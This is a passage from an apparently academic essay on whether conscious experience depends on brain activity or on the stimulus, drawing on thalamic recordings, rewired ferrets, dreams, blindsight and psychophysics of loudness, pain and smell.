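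A defender of these theories can also say that some other structure does the thalamus's job for smell. Kay and Sherman proposed in 2006 that the olfactory bulb does, because it too sits between the receptors and the cortex, limits how much information gets through, and has a similar arrangement of cells. Young replies that the bulb is more than a relay. Work on zebrafish suggests that it represents an odour by a pattern of activity that spreads over the whole bulb and changes over time. But the thalamus is also more than a relay, which weakens this reply. Young's better reply is that even if the bulb resembles the visual relay, that doesn't help theories that need the thalamus to combine information from different senses.

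The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2008 brain-imaging study by Plailly and colleagues, in which people tried to detect either a faint odour or a tone. When they attended to odours, activity in the areas along the route through the mediodorsal nucleus became more closely linked. Plailly and colleagues concluded that this route is active when people "consciously analyze smells". Young objects that people only had to detect whether an odour was present, which involves little analysis, and that they had to sniff for three seconds at a signal, which could itself have engaged the thalamus. Sniffing cannot explain the difference if people sniffed just as much while listening for the tone. Still, a stronger link during attention doesn't show that the link is necessary for smelling anything.

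The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella uses smell as the model case for his passive frame theory, which holds that consciousness exists to let competing urges influence voluntary action together. The circuits for smell are simpler than those for vision and involve fewer regions of the cortex, so it should be easier to find out which regions consciousness needs. The results so far are mixed. Some patients have lost their sense of smell completely after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, but others with damage there still detect odours normally. Young complains that theorists have generalised from vision to smell without checking that the two work alike, and generalising from smell to vision carries the same risk.

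### Recordings from the human thalamus

Direct recordings suggest that the thalamus does more for conscious perception than deliver signals. In 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues published recordings from five men who had electrodes in their brains as part of treatment for severe headaches. In the task, described by Dolan (2025) in *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*, a striped pattern appeared briefly to one side of the point the men were looking at. It was sometimes so faint that they saw it on only some trials. They moved their eyes to report whether they had seen it, but could not prepare this movement until after a delay, so the earliest differences in the recordings between seen and unseen patterns were unlikely to come from preparing to report.

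These differences began about 200 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. They were earlier and stronger in the mediodorsal nucleus and the *intralaminar nuclei* than in the ventral nuclei of the thalamus or the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The intralaminar nuclei are small cell groups with widespread connections to the cortex. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, slow rhythms in the mediodorsal and intralaminar nuclei also drove activity in the prefrontal cortex. Activity in these regions distinguished seen from unseen patterns better than it distinguished faint from strong ones or leftward from rightward eye movements. Fang and colleagues concluded that these nuclei act as a gate to conscious perception.

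Other recordings also link activity in the thalamus to whether people perceive a stimulus. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* reports that an electrical response in the thalamus of seven patients differed between faces they saw and faces they missed. In *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, researchers recorded single cells during brain surgery while awake patients tried to detect faint vibrations on the palm, and some cells in the thalamus responded differently depending on whether the patients felt the vibration. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* reports that the timing of slow rhythms in the mediodorsal nucleus predicted whether six patients would detect an upcoming image.

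However, Fang and colleagues recorded only from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex, so their results show that these nuclei responded before the prefrontal cortex, but not that they responded before the visual cortex. A 2026 review, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, describes an earlier study in which areas of the visual cortex began to respond differently to recognised and unrecognised images after only about 150 milliseconds. The tasks differed, so the two times can't be compared directly, but the gate may open because the visual cortex has already detected something. According to the review, it is still unclear whether the responses in the thalamus are part of what makes a perception conscious, or come just before or after it.

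Changing the activity of the thalamus tests its role more directly. In 2025, researchers aimed weak ultrasound at different parts of the thalamus while healthy people looked at images that were hard to see. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* reports that stimulating the lower front part improved object recognition. This shows that the thalamus affects what people can perceive, but recognition could have improved because the brain processed the images better before they became conscious.

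These findings are consistent with the evidence from smell. The nuclei that Fang and colleagues singled out are not the first-order relay for vision, and olfactory signals reach one of them through the olfactory cortex. Smell shows that not every sense needs a first-order relay, but every sense might still need a gate. Recording from the intralaminar nuclei while people try to detect faint odours would be a better test of that.

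For the inside-view account, though, a gate is only part of the explanation. It affects whether someone sees the pattern at all, but may have nothing to do with why seeing it is unlike hearing a tone. Fang's team also thinks the cortex supplies the richness of experience, according to the British Psychological Society.

### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

If the route explains why seeing differs from hearing, sending signals from the eyes along the route from the ears should make light seem like sound. People have long imagined a person with crossed nerves who hears lightning and sees thunder. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues came close to carrying out this rerouting in ferrets, whose brains are still quite immature at birth.

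*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. Researchers damage one of the retina's usual targets in the midbrain and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the thalamus. Fibres from the retina then grow into the medial geniculate nucleus, the relay for hearing. This nucleus stays connected to the auditory cortex, which therefore develops with signals from the eyes. The same kind of surgery can send signals from the eyes to the relay for touch, as *Induction of functional retinal projections to the somatosensory system* (1985) reported.

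As a result, the auditory cortex developed a map of the visual field. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) also reports groups of cells that responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, which is typical of the visual cortex.

In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested how light seemed to ferrets whose visual signals had been rerouted to the auditory cortex. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, so the animal could learn the task with the normal side. The ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared in the part of the visual field covered by the normal side, and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, and the ferrets went left. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that if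 activity in the auditory cortex always felt like hearing, the light should have seemed like a sound and the ferrets should have gone right.

The ferrets might have been using some leftover part of the normal visual pathway. To check this, the researchers destroyed the visual relay on the rewired side, and the animals still responded to the lights about as well as before. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex instead, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting these lights but could still detect sounds (Makin and Krakauer, 2023, *Against cortical reorganisation*). The ferrets had therefore been using the rewired auditory cortex to detect the lights.

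This experiment comes closest to settling the routing argument, because it changes the route and leaves the eye alone. But the ferrets had only two choices. Going left shows that the light seemed more like other lights than like a sound, though it could still have seemed strange. Hurley and Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, also mention a doubt that the philosopher Ned Block expressed to them. The auditory cortex might have taken over the job of vision while producing the same kind of experience as before, so that the ferret responded to the light as it does to other lights but experienced it as something like a sound. As with the monkeys that gained a third cone pigment, no behavioural test could rule this out.

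Makin and Krakauer instead argue that the cortex never takes on truly new functions, and that the ferrets only had to detect a light, a very general task. They think the auditory cortex could do this because it already worked much like the visual cortex. Even normal ferrets have some visual inputs there, which *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* set out to trace. These points matter for theories of how flexible the brain is, but they do little to support the routing argument. If the auditory cortex still worked mostly as it originally had and the light still seemed like a light, it is even harder to believe that where signals arrive determines which sense they belong to.

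### Touch and the visual cortex of blind people

Unlike ferrets, people can describe what they feel. The visual cortex of people who have been blind from an early age becomes active when they read Braille. Hurley and Noë describe an experiment in which researchers disrupted this activity with magnetic pulses from outside the head. The blind readers made mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots, or dots that made no sense. In sighted people, the same pulses had no effect on touch, although they can disrupt vision.

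Disrupting a brain area can spoil an experience of touch even if activity there would not produce one. In 2008 Ptito and colleagues found evidence that activity in the visual cortex of blind people can produce one. When they applied magnetic pulses to that area in blind Braille readers who were not touching anything, some of the readers felt touches on their fingers. Stimulating the same area in sighted people typically produces flashes of light.

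The human evidence counts against Block's doubt, but less conclusively than Hurley and Noë think. Someone blind from birth has never knowingly had a visual experience, and so might not recognise one. But a flash of light has no obvious connection with the fingers, so if people say they feel a touch on a fingertip, the simplest explanation is that they do.

A more serious problem is that the pulses, like Penfield's electrode, may also have activated connected areas. In a blind Braille reader, those areas could include the somatosensory cortex. If so, the visual cortex would have triggered the experience by activating another area, and the kind of experience its own activity supports would not have changed.

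### When an area of cortex keeps its old quality

Hurley and Noë use these cases to ask whether the quality of an experience depends on the area of the cortex that is active or on the source of its input. Suppose that signals from the eyes start to arrive in the area that normally receives signals from the ears. If the person then hears something, the area has kept its old quality, which Hurley and Noë call *dominance*. If the person sees something, the area has taken on the quality that goes with its new input, which they call *deference*. The ferrets and the Braille readers are their main examples of deference between senses.

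Hurley and Noë also give examples of dominance. Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the missing hand when someone strokes their face. Hurley and Noë took this to mean that signals from the face had invaded the hand's area of the cortex, which went on producing feelings in the hand. Schone and colleagues found no such invasion in their scans, so this example is now much weaker.

Their other example is *synaesthesia*, in which a stimulus to one sense regularly produces an experience that belongs to another. Someone might see yellow on hearing the word "Wednesday". In a 2002 imaging study, spoken words activated a colour area of the visual cortex in people with this kind of synaesthesia but not in others. If signals from the ears reach that area and make the person see colours, the area still produces its usual kind of experience despite the new input. Hurley and Noë admit that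 nobody knows whether unusual connections cause synaesthesia.

Synaesthesia seems to be a case in which a brain area does not defer to input from another sense. Another suggestion is that areas defer when the rerouting happens early in life, before the brain's organization has become stable. This fits the results from the ferrets and the Braille readers well, and Hurley and Noë agree that early rerouting might be necessary. They doubt that it is sufficient, partly because of synaesthesia. The suggestion also would not explain why timing makes a difference.

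Their own proposal is that the character of an experience depends on how sensory signals change as the animal moves. When a ferret turns its head, a light sweeps across its retina, and the signals change in a way that is typical of vision wherever they go in the brain. A synaesthete's yellow doesn't change in this way when they look to one side, so nothing causes the colour area to process its input as sound. The proposal explains these examples well, but it was designed to. It also has trouble explaining touches that people feel while keeping still, such as those from a brain implant, unless the experience depends on what the brain has learned from earlier movements.

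Dominance would support the routing argument. If the same signal from the ear produced a sound in one area and a colour in another, what someone experiences would depend on where the brain sends the signal, a striking case of internal dependence. Deference counts against the argument, because the signal from the light went to the wrong area and the light still seemed like a light. It also suits naive realists, who can say that the ferret went on seeing the light by an unusual route.

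But deference is also compatible with internal dependence. Signals from the eyes reshaped the ferret's auditory cortex, which developed a map of the visual field and cells that preferred particular angles. Perhaps the light seemed like a light because this area had begun to process its input as the visual cortex does. The experiment changed where the processing happens, and can't show what would have happened if the auditory cortex had kept processing its input as sound.

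The ferrets' signals still went through the thalamus, but through the relay for hearing instead of the one for vision, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether smell would be different if it had a relay. Some evidence suggests that a sense's connections affect its ties to emotion, which was the more promising part of the argument from smell. *Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway* (2004) found that animals learned to fear a light more quickly when signals from their eyes went through the auditory pathway. This is a difference in learning, and the light may not have looked any different to the animals.

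## Dreams, hallucinations and brain injuries

In the rerouting experiments, a light still caused whatever the ferrets saw, but dreams usually occur without such a light. Someone dreaming in a dark, quiet room can see a garden, pick a strawberry and hear a friend speak. Hallucinations also involve experience without a matching stimulus. Conversely, after some brain injuries the eyes respond normally to a stimulus, but the person does not experience its colour, or perhaps has no visual experience of it at all.

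### Dreams as simulated worlds

Antti Revonsuo, who studies consciousness and dreaming, regards dreams as the clearest sign that the brain can simulate a world. *Consciousness as reality-modeling and world-simulation* describes a forerunner of this idea from 1991, when Llinás and Paré argued that waking and dreaming depend on the same system, which links the thalamus and the cortex. They argued that this system generates consciousness by itself and that the senses only constrain it during waking life. In 1995, Revonsuo proposed that a dream is a virtual reality in the brain, with a virtual self at the centre of a virtual world. He thinks waking experience is also a virtual reality, but with different causes. In dreams, the brain sometimes combines colours, shapes and movements wrongly, which produces odd objects and people.

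The philosophers Norman Malcolm and Daniel Dennett questioned whether dreams are experiences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes the later work of Revonsuo, Thomas Metzinger and Jennifer Windt as "a complete turn of the tides". People can usually describe a dream only after they wake, so the evidence depends on memory as well as on report. Still, few researchers now doubt that people have experiences while they dream.

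Revonsuo concludes that dreams refute any theory on which consciousness consists partly in an animal's interaction with its surroundings. If Thompson meant his view that the whole animal perceives to cover all experience, dreams are a serious problem for it, because someone asleep and dreaming of a garden is hardly interacting with the bedroom and isn't interacting with a garden at all. The problem is less serious if past interaction counts. The dreamer learned what gardens are like by walking around in them, and dreams don't show that a brain without such a history could dream of one.

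Dreams also don't settle what happens when someone is awake, so Revonsuo's claim that all experiences are, in their intrinsic character, no different from dreams goes beyond the evidence. A recorded message can sound exactly like a phone call from a friend, and the same loudspeaker produces both, but only the call puts the listener in touch with the friend. A naive realist can likewise treat dreaming and seeing as different kinds of state, even if the dreamer can't tell them apart and both use the same parts of the brain. On this view, the strawberry is part of the experience of seeing it, while a dream doesn't have to include anything outside the brain. This position is consistent, but it has to explain dreamed redness, as it had to explain olo. It is also harder to defend if the brain could be in exactly the same state in both cases, which is where the philosophical argument from hallucination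 starts.

### Hallucinations after loss of sight

Some people who lose much of their sight begin to see things that aren't there, such as patterns, faces or figures. Doctors call this Charles Bonnet syndrome, after the eighteenth-century naturalist and philosopher who described it. Bonnet thought that such hallucinations come from the same specialised parts of the brain that people use for ordinary seeing. According to ffytche (2013), in *The Hallucinating Brain*, brain imaging largely supports him.

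ffytche and his colleagues had used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to study people with the syndrome. Their hallucinations of colours, faces, textures and objects went along with activity in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain, beyond the primary visual cortex. What people saw also matched the specialities of the areas that were active.

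This is better evidence about specific qualities than dreams provide, because it links a particular kind of content to a particular place in the brain while the person is awake. But it is a correlation, and the scans don't show that activity in a colour area would produce colour if the rest of the brain were inactive, or that the activity came before the experience. These people had also spent years seeing real colours and faces before their sight failed.

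In the hollow mask illusion, people see the hollow inside of a mask as an ordinary, protruding face. A hollow face lit from below and an ordinary face lit from above can send similar patterns of light and shade to the eye, so the light alone may not determine which one is there. The illusion persists even when people know the mask is hollow, which Gregory took to mean that the brain's perceptual hypotheses can be isolated from what a person believes. Dreamers, by contrast, usually believe what they see. The illusion also depends much more on a stimulus than a dream does, since the mask is what looks like a face.

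Gregory gives a similar example from hearing. A recording of applause can sound like frying bacon when heard in the kitchen and like rain when heard in the garden on a dull day. The sound is the same each time, but the listener's expectations change.

### Telling imagination from perception

If the brain can produce experiences by itself, it needs a way to tell them from perception. Gregory guesses that vivid sensations mark the present moment. This fits what happens when someone looks hard at a red tie, then closes their eyes and imagines it, because the imagined red is far dimmer. Gregory also mentions the psychologist Alexander Luria's subject S, who imagined things so vividly that he confused imagined traffic lights with real ones. Dreams seem to be an exception because they are vivid too, but Gregory answers that a sleeper isn't acting on the world, so doesn't need to know what is happening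 now.

People can confuse imagining with seeing because imagining reuses the visual system. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, using the example of someone who imagines turning a sofa to work out whether it will fit through the front door. The answer will be right only if the imagined sofa behaves like a real one, and the brain's knowledge of how objects look as they turn is in the connections it uses for seeing. A separate system for imagining would need a copy of all those connections, because a copy of the image alone would not show how the sofa looks as it turns. Caltech's *Imagine That* describes recordings from single neurons in people with epilepsy, which also showed that imagining an object uses neurons from the visual system.

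In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Nadine Dijkstra and others looked for the signal that separates the two. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails* reports that 26 people lay in a scanner and looked for faint diagonal stripes in a noisy image, which were there on half of the trials. At the same time, they imagined stripes that sloped either the same way as these or the other way. When the slopes matched and the imagined stripes were vivid, people more often said they saw real stripes, even when there were none.

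The strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, predicted whether people would say they saw real stripes, both when stripes were present and when they were not. Dijkstra's team thinks that imagining and seeing both add to this signal, and that another region, the anterior insula, compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, faint stripes contribute 7 and ordinary imagining contributes 4. Neither passes the threshold alone, but together they reach 11 and the stripes seem real. Very vivid imagining could pass it without any stripes. An earlier study, *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023), also found that imagined and perceived signals mix. The researchers gave each person only one trial, because people quickly learn that some stimuli are real.

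Strength can't be the only clue. Dijkstra told Scientific American, in *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, that even someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably not take it to be real. The results so far are also correlations, and the team still has to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real. People also answered a yes-or-no question about something barely visible, so imagining stripes might have made them readier to say "yes" without making the screen look any different. The link with vividness counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

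The finding helps the inside-view account explain how one system could produce both a model of what is there and a simulation of what might be. But imagining a strawberry is also a conscious experience, so the signal that marks something as real can't be what makes an experience conscious.

### A man who lost colour

*Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* describes a man known as MS, who had a brain infection, probably viral encephalitis, in 1970, when he was 22. It left him with cerebral achromatopsia, colour blindness caused by damage to the cortex. Decades later he still did no better than chance at telling colours apart. His ability to see fine detail on an eye chart was intact, and he did better than chance at telling glossy surfaces from matt ones, but he failed with textures.

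MS's trouble isn't in his cones, and his brain still uses their signals. Heywood and Kentridge report in *Achromatopsia, color vision and cortex* that people with complete achromatopsia can readily see a shape, or see it move, when it differs from its background only in colour, even though they can't tell the two colours apart. It is as if someone could see the outline of a red strawberry against an equally bright green leaf without seeing any red or green.

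Kentridge, Heywood and Cowey (2004), in *Chromatic edges, surfaces and constancies in cerebral achromatopsia*, found a likely reason. The light reaching the eye from a surface depends on the lighting as well as on the surface, so the visual system has to compare surfaces across a scene. Suppose patch A reflects twice as much long-wave light as its neighbour B, and B reflects three times as much as C. Multiplying the ratios at the two edges, a step called edge integration, shows that A reflects six times as much as C. This figure stays the same if the long-wave light in the room doubles. In simple displays, MS and people with normal vision both responded mainly to the contrast between a patch and its immediate background. In more complex displays, other people's perception changed as edge integration predicts, but MS's still depended on the local contrast. They concluded that MS had lost edge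 integration and that this loss is closely related to his lack of colour experience.

Damage like this can show that a process is needed for an experience, while a hallucination or an implant can show that brain activity is enough for one when the usual stimulus is missing. The two kinds of evidence agree about colour. MS's brain damage includes the fusiform gyrus and nearby cortex on both sides, and the people with Charles Bonnet syndrome saw colours when cortex on the underside of the brain, where the fusiform gyrus lies, was active. Seeing colour is therefore unlikely to depend only on the eyes and the light.

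However, the case of MS fits selection better than it first appears to. If he can no longer work out which surfaces reflect which light, he has lost the ability to detect surface colours and can detect only differences at edges. A naive realist would then expect him not to see colours. Evidence for internal dependence would have to come from a patient who detected the same surface colours as everyone else but experienced them differently.

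It is also hard to say which part of the damage matters. MS can't recognise faces or many objects either, and he has lost the left half of his visual field because the infection destroyed the primary visual cortex on the right. Damage on one side of the brain usually removes colour from the opposite half of the visual field, but *The anatomy of cerebral achromatopsia* describes a woman, Madame D., who showed no such loss after bleeding in the left side of her brain. After a second bleed, on the right, she lost colour everywhere. Perhaps the right side had been serving both halves of her visual field, or perhaps the first bleed spared something important, but we can't tell which from one patient.

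### Blindsight and patient GY

Some signals from the eyes reach other visual areas without passing through the primary visual cortex. People who lose part of the primary visual cortex usually say they are blind in the corresponding part of their visual field, but some can still answer questions about things shown there. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz named this *blindsight*.

The most studied patient, GY, was in a traffic accident when he was eight. It destroyed the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain, except for a small part that serves the centre of vision. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) collects many of GY's results. GY said he had lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When researchers flashed a bright white spot about the size of a thumbnail on that side, he consistently reported nothing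 unless it was near the centre or the midline. Yet in some conditions, when he had to choose which way something was moving, he was right almost every time.

His abilities are narrower than such scores suggest. In one experiment he told red from blue 92% of the time, but when he closed his eyes and opened them after the colour had appeared, he scored only 48%, which is chance. He seems to have used the sudden change when the colour came on. In a similar test with red and green, he said red gave him a stronger feeling. Another patient, DB, could distinguish an X from an O, but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he was probably using the angles of the lines rather than the shapes.

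### Whether these patients see after all

Phillips argues that people with blindsight have conscious vision, but that it is so poor and strange that they don't report it as seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone detects a stimulus from how much evidence they want before they say "yes".

For example, suppose a signal in the brain has an average strength of 0 when the screen is blank and 2 when there is a spot, with a standard deviation of 1 across trials. A cautious person who says "yes" only when the signal is above 3 will report about 16% of the spots and almost never report one on a blank trial. Now suppose the same person has to say which of two intervals contained a spot. If they pick the interval with the stronger signal, they will be right about 92% of the time. The low rate of "yes" answers and the high score come from the same signal, which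 might be conscious in both tasks.

In this example, the neutral threshold is halfway between 0 and 2, and the cautious threshold is two standard deviations above it. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's threshold was about that cautious. With moving stimuli, his caution explained the whole difference between his "yes" answers and his forced choices.

What patients report also depends on how the question is worded. When researchers asked GY to press a button if he was "aware of" something, rather than if he "saw" it, he responded across most of his blind field. He described moving things as "a black shadow moving on a black background". Another patient, SL, could say either that she had seen the stimulus or that she had guessed. When she used a four-point scale instead, she reported "weak experience" in some cases that would have counted as guesses, and she did no better than chance when she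 reported no experience.

*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All of them reported at least some experiences in the blind part of their visual field, though four did so on fewer than 10% of trials. At first, one man reported experiencing nothing there. But his pupils, blinks and tiny eye movements responded to the images, so the researchers interviewed him and asked him to report any sensation at all. They found that he regularly had a "feeling of movement" or vibration when an image appeared, and had not realised that the images were causing it.

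Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that many patients have some awareness, but they doubt that it explains what the patients can do. A person can't work out which way something is moving from a vague feeling that it is there. They note that SL was at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness on more than half of the trials. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, describe something similar called "blindsense", in which patients correctly report a non-visual feeling when a stimulus is present but do no better than chance when they have to make a visual choice about it. About half of the patients in one group showed this pattern, which remains controversial. If patients can be aware of a stimulus without being able to make correct choices about it, it is a little easier to believe that they can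 make correct choices without being aware of it.

Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers showed weaker stimuli to GY's good side so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, which suggests that he wasn't simply more cautious there. However, his bets there were a poorer guide to whether his answers were right.

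Phillips replies that equal scores don't mean equal experiences. Two drivers can both tell that a traffic light means stop, one from its colour and the other, who is colour-blind, from the position of the lit lamp. If GY's experience on his blind side is hardly like seeing, he may well be more reluctant to call it awareness, even when it helps him answer. This is a fair point about the scores, but it explains the bets less well. If GY had a usable experience on each trial, one would expect him to have learned over the years when to trust it.

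Researchers also disagree about GY's responses to stationary stimuli. His forced choices were better than his "yes" and "no" answers predicted, even after Azzopardi and Cowey corrected for his caution. Phillips adopts their suggestion that his threshold for saying "yes" wavered from trial to trial, which would make his detection look worse than it was. Michel and Lau ask why it would waver for stationary stimuli but not for moving ones, and suggest that it did so because he had no experience of the stationary ones to help keep it steady. Neither side has direct evidence of the cause.

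The case for some degraded awareness in many of these patients is now strong. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients rate their awareness on graded scales, but does not deny that blindsight is possible. It is still unclear whether any patient ever makes accurate choices about a stimulus without experiencing it, and more of the same testing may not settle the question. Much of the evidence comes from GY, whose brain has had time since childhood to form unusual connections and who knows what the experimenters are looking for. Nobody has mapped DB's damage properly, because surgeons left metal clips in his brain. The dispute is also about experiences that patients don't report, so their reports can't settle it, and neither can their eye movements or pupil responses. Kronemer and colleagues found that one of their patients had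 blink and eye-movement responses to images she rarely reported, but they could not tell whether those responses were unconscious.

### Models without experience

If GY really can tell which way something is moving with no experience of it, some state of his brain represents the direction, correctly or incorrectly, and guides his answer. Representing the world would then not be enough for experience. This would refute the claim that any model of the world is conscious, provided that what GY has left counts as a model. It would still be consistent with the view that experiences are representations of some special kind.

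Blindsight may not involve the kind of model that the inside-view account describes. The patients seem to lose shapes and objects, and noticing sudden changes is much less than the rich simulation of a dream. Metzinger requires a conscious model to present a whole world, as present now, to a subject who takes it for the real one. An isolated signal about movement on the right might not meet those conditions. A defender of the account can therefore accept that blindsight is unconscious, but must then explain why meeting such conditions should make a model conscious. If Phillips is right, blindsight is no longer a counterexample, but that gives no positive reason to think that modelling is enough for consciousness.

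Blackmore's version could still be true even if blindsight were complete. She could say that GY's model of the moving light is conscious but "me-now" has not incorporated it, and that he is therefore telling the truth when he says he saw nothing.

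## Whether experience matches the brain or the stimulus more closely

Hallucinations and brain injuries can show which brain activity goes with seeing colour, but not whether that activity determines how each colour looks. A better test is to compare many experiences at once. Suppose chemical A is closer in structure to chemical B but smells more like chemical C. If the brain also responds similarly to A and C, that response is probably related to how they smell.

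Pautz bases his case for internal dependence on comparisons like this. He argues that similarities among experiences often match the physical stimuli badly and the brain's responses well. *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism*, his chapter in Richard Brown's collection *Consciousness Inside and Out* (2014), presents his evidence on loudness, pain and smell. His evidence on colour comes partly from recordings from monkeys.

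### From judgments to distances

Researchers can map a quality space by asking people to rate how different each pair of colours looks, say from 0 to 10. A technique called *multidimensional scaling* then represents each colour as a point and moves the points until the distances between them fit the ratings as well as possible. The table gives invented ratings for four colours, with wavelengths of 650 nanometres for red, 580 for yellow, 520 for green and 470 for blue.

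| Pair | How different they look | Difference in wavelength (nm) | Difference in brain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 7 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Yellow and green | 7 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Green and blue | 7 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Blue and red | 7 | 180 | 0.6 |
| Red and green | 10 | 130 | 0.9 |
| Yellow and blue | 10 | 110 | 0.8 |

Red, yellow and green form a triangle rather than a line. If yellow were on a line between red and green, those two would be 7 + 7 = 14 apart, but people rate them only 10 apart. Adding blue produces a square with sides of 7 and diagonals of about 9.9, which fits all six ratings almost perfectly. Adding more colours would turn the square into something like the colour circle.

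The last column is calculated from brain responses. Each colour produces a list of numbers, such as the firing rates of a few hundred cells, and researchers commonly measure the difference between two colours as one minus the correlation between their lists. They then check how well each column predicts the ratings. Here the correlation with the ratings is 0.31 for wavelength and 0.94 for the brain responses. The method compares patterns of activity, so it doesn't matter where in the area the cells are.

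Wavelength matches experience poorly in this example partly because it is a poor choice of physical measure. A measure based on how strongly each light excites the three cone types would match much better, and it can also be calculated from the light. Much of the dispute about Pautz's evidence is about which physical measures make a fair comparison.

### Loudness

Loudness has only one dimension, so researchers can ask people to rate it with numbers and see how fast the ratings grow with the sound's intensity. A tenfold rise in a sound's intensity, or 10 decibels, makes it about twice as loud. Loudness therefore grows roughly as intensity to the power of 0.3, since 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2.

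Pautz states this rule for amplitude, the size of the pressure changes in the air, but it holds for intensity, the power that the sound carries. Intensity is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a tenfold rise in amplitude is a hundredfold rise in intensity and makes the sound about four times as loud. His point still holds, because loudness grows more slowly than either quantity. But the shape of the curve depends on which quantity one picks. The exponent is 0.3 for intensity and 0.6 for amplitude, and plotting loudness against amplitude to the power of 0.6 would give a straight line. The fact that loudness is not proportional to intensity is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the brain contributes anything.

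Loudness also depends on several features of a sound at once, which is more telling. Two equally intense tones that are close in frequency sound only slightly louder together than one of them alone. If their frequencies differ by more than a certain amount, called the *critical band*, their loudnesses add. Tones within one band act like a single sound of twice the intensity, which by the power rule is 2 to the power of 0.3, or about 1.2 times as loud. Tones in separate bands are about twice as loud as one, although the total power is the same. A physical quantity that matched loudness would have to take account of these bands, and it is hard to see why anyone would define such a quantity except to describe hearing.

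However, the bands begin in the ear. Tones that are close in frequency move the same stretch of the basilar membrane, and the membrane also does much of the compression that makes loudness grow slowly with intensity. These peculiarities of the ear are compatible with selection, just as those of the cones are.

Pautz's chapter also cites evidence from later stages. In a 2007 brain-imaging study, Langers and colleagues found that activity in the auditory cortex followed loudness more closely than intensity. Röhl and colleagues (2011) suggested that the auditory cortex receives a signal that depends on the sound's pressure and range of frequencies, and that a further component rises in proportion to loudness. The brain might contribute that further component. But if the ear has already done most of the conversion from intensity to loudness, activity at every later stage should follow loudness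 better than intensity, whether or not the later stages change the signal.

### Pain

Pain from heat grows faster than the temperature that causes it. Price and colleagues found in 1994 that people's pain ratings rise as a power of the temperature, with an exponent of about 3.2, and that the pain roughly doubles between 47 and 50 °C. These two figures are consistent only if temperature is measured from about 35 °C, close to the normal temperature of the skin. The temperature then rises from 12 degrees to 15, and (15/12) to the power of 3.2 is about 2. If temperature were measured from the freezing point of water, the same exponent would make the pain at 50 °C only about 1.2 times as strong as at 47 °C. As with loudness, the curve depends on how one chooses to measure the stimulus.

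Pautz compares these ratings with three studies of the brain. Coghill and colleagues (1999) measured blood flow and found that it rose in proportion to reported pain in many areas. In the middle part of the thalamus, it rose by about 0.5 units for each point on the rating scale. The average rating at 50 °C was 15.6, so the expected rise was 7.8 units, and the measured rise was 7.07. Timmermann and colleagues (2001) caused pain with a laser, recorded the brain's magnetic fields, and reported that the strength of the response in the primary somatosensory cortex matched people's ratings precisely. Kenshalo and colleagues (2000) recorded from single cells in the same area in monkeys and found that the cells' firing rate roughly doubled between 47 and 50 °C.

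Pautz describes all this as evidence about firing rates, but only the monkey study measured firing, and the pain ratings came from humans. The philosophers David Hilbert and Colin Klein, whose reply to Pautz is in Brown's collection, add that large injuries to the primary somatosensory cortex don't reliably remove pain, and that stimulating this area doesn't reliably cause it. Pautz answers that his argument does not need this particular area, since Coghill found the same relation in many others. This is fair, but it makes it harder to know which areas affect how the pain feels. Stronger heat also attracts more attention and creates a stronger urge to pull away, so activity in some areas may be related to the attention or the urge instead of the feeling of pain.

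Experiments that keep the heat the same are more useful. Rainville and colleagues (1997) used hypnotic suggestions to make the same heat seem more or less unpleasant, and activity changed in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in the somatosensory cortex. When Hofbauer and colleagues (2001) instead gave suggestions about how strong the pain was, activity in the somatosensory cortex changed. People under hypnosis might report what the experimenter wants to hear, but that would not easily explain why the two kinds of suggestion affected different areas. These studies are fairly good evidence that changes in the brain can alter a pain without any change in its cause. They tell us less about perception in general, because many naive realists never thought their theory applied to pain.

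### Smell

Carvone comes in two forms whose molecules are mirror images. One smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, yet some other mirror-image pairs smell the same. A chemical's smell can also change with its concentration. According to Malnic and colleagues (1999), people describe thioterpineol as smelling of tropical fruit when it is weak, grapefruit when it is stronger, and a stench when it is stronger still.

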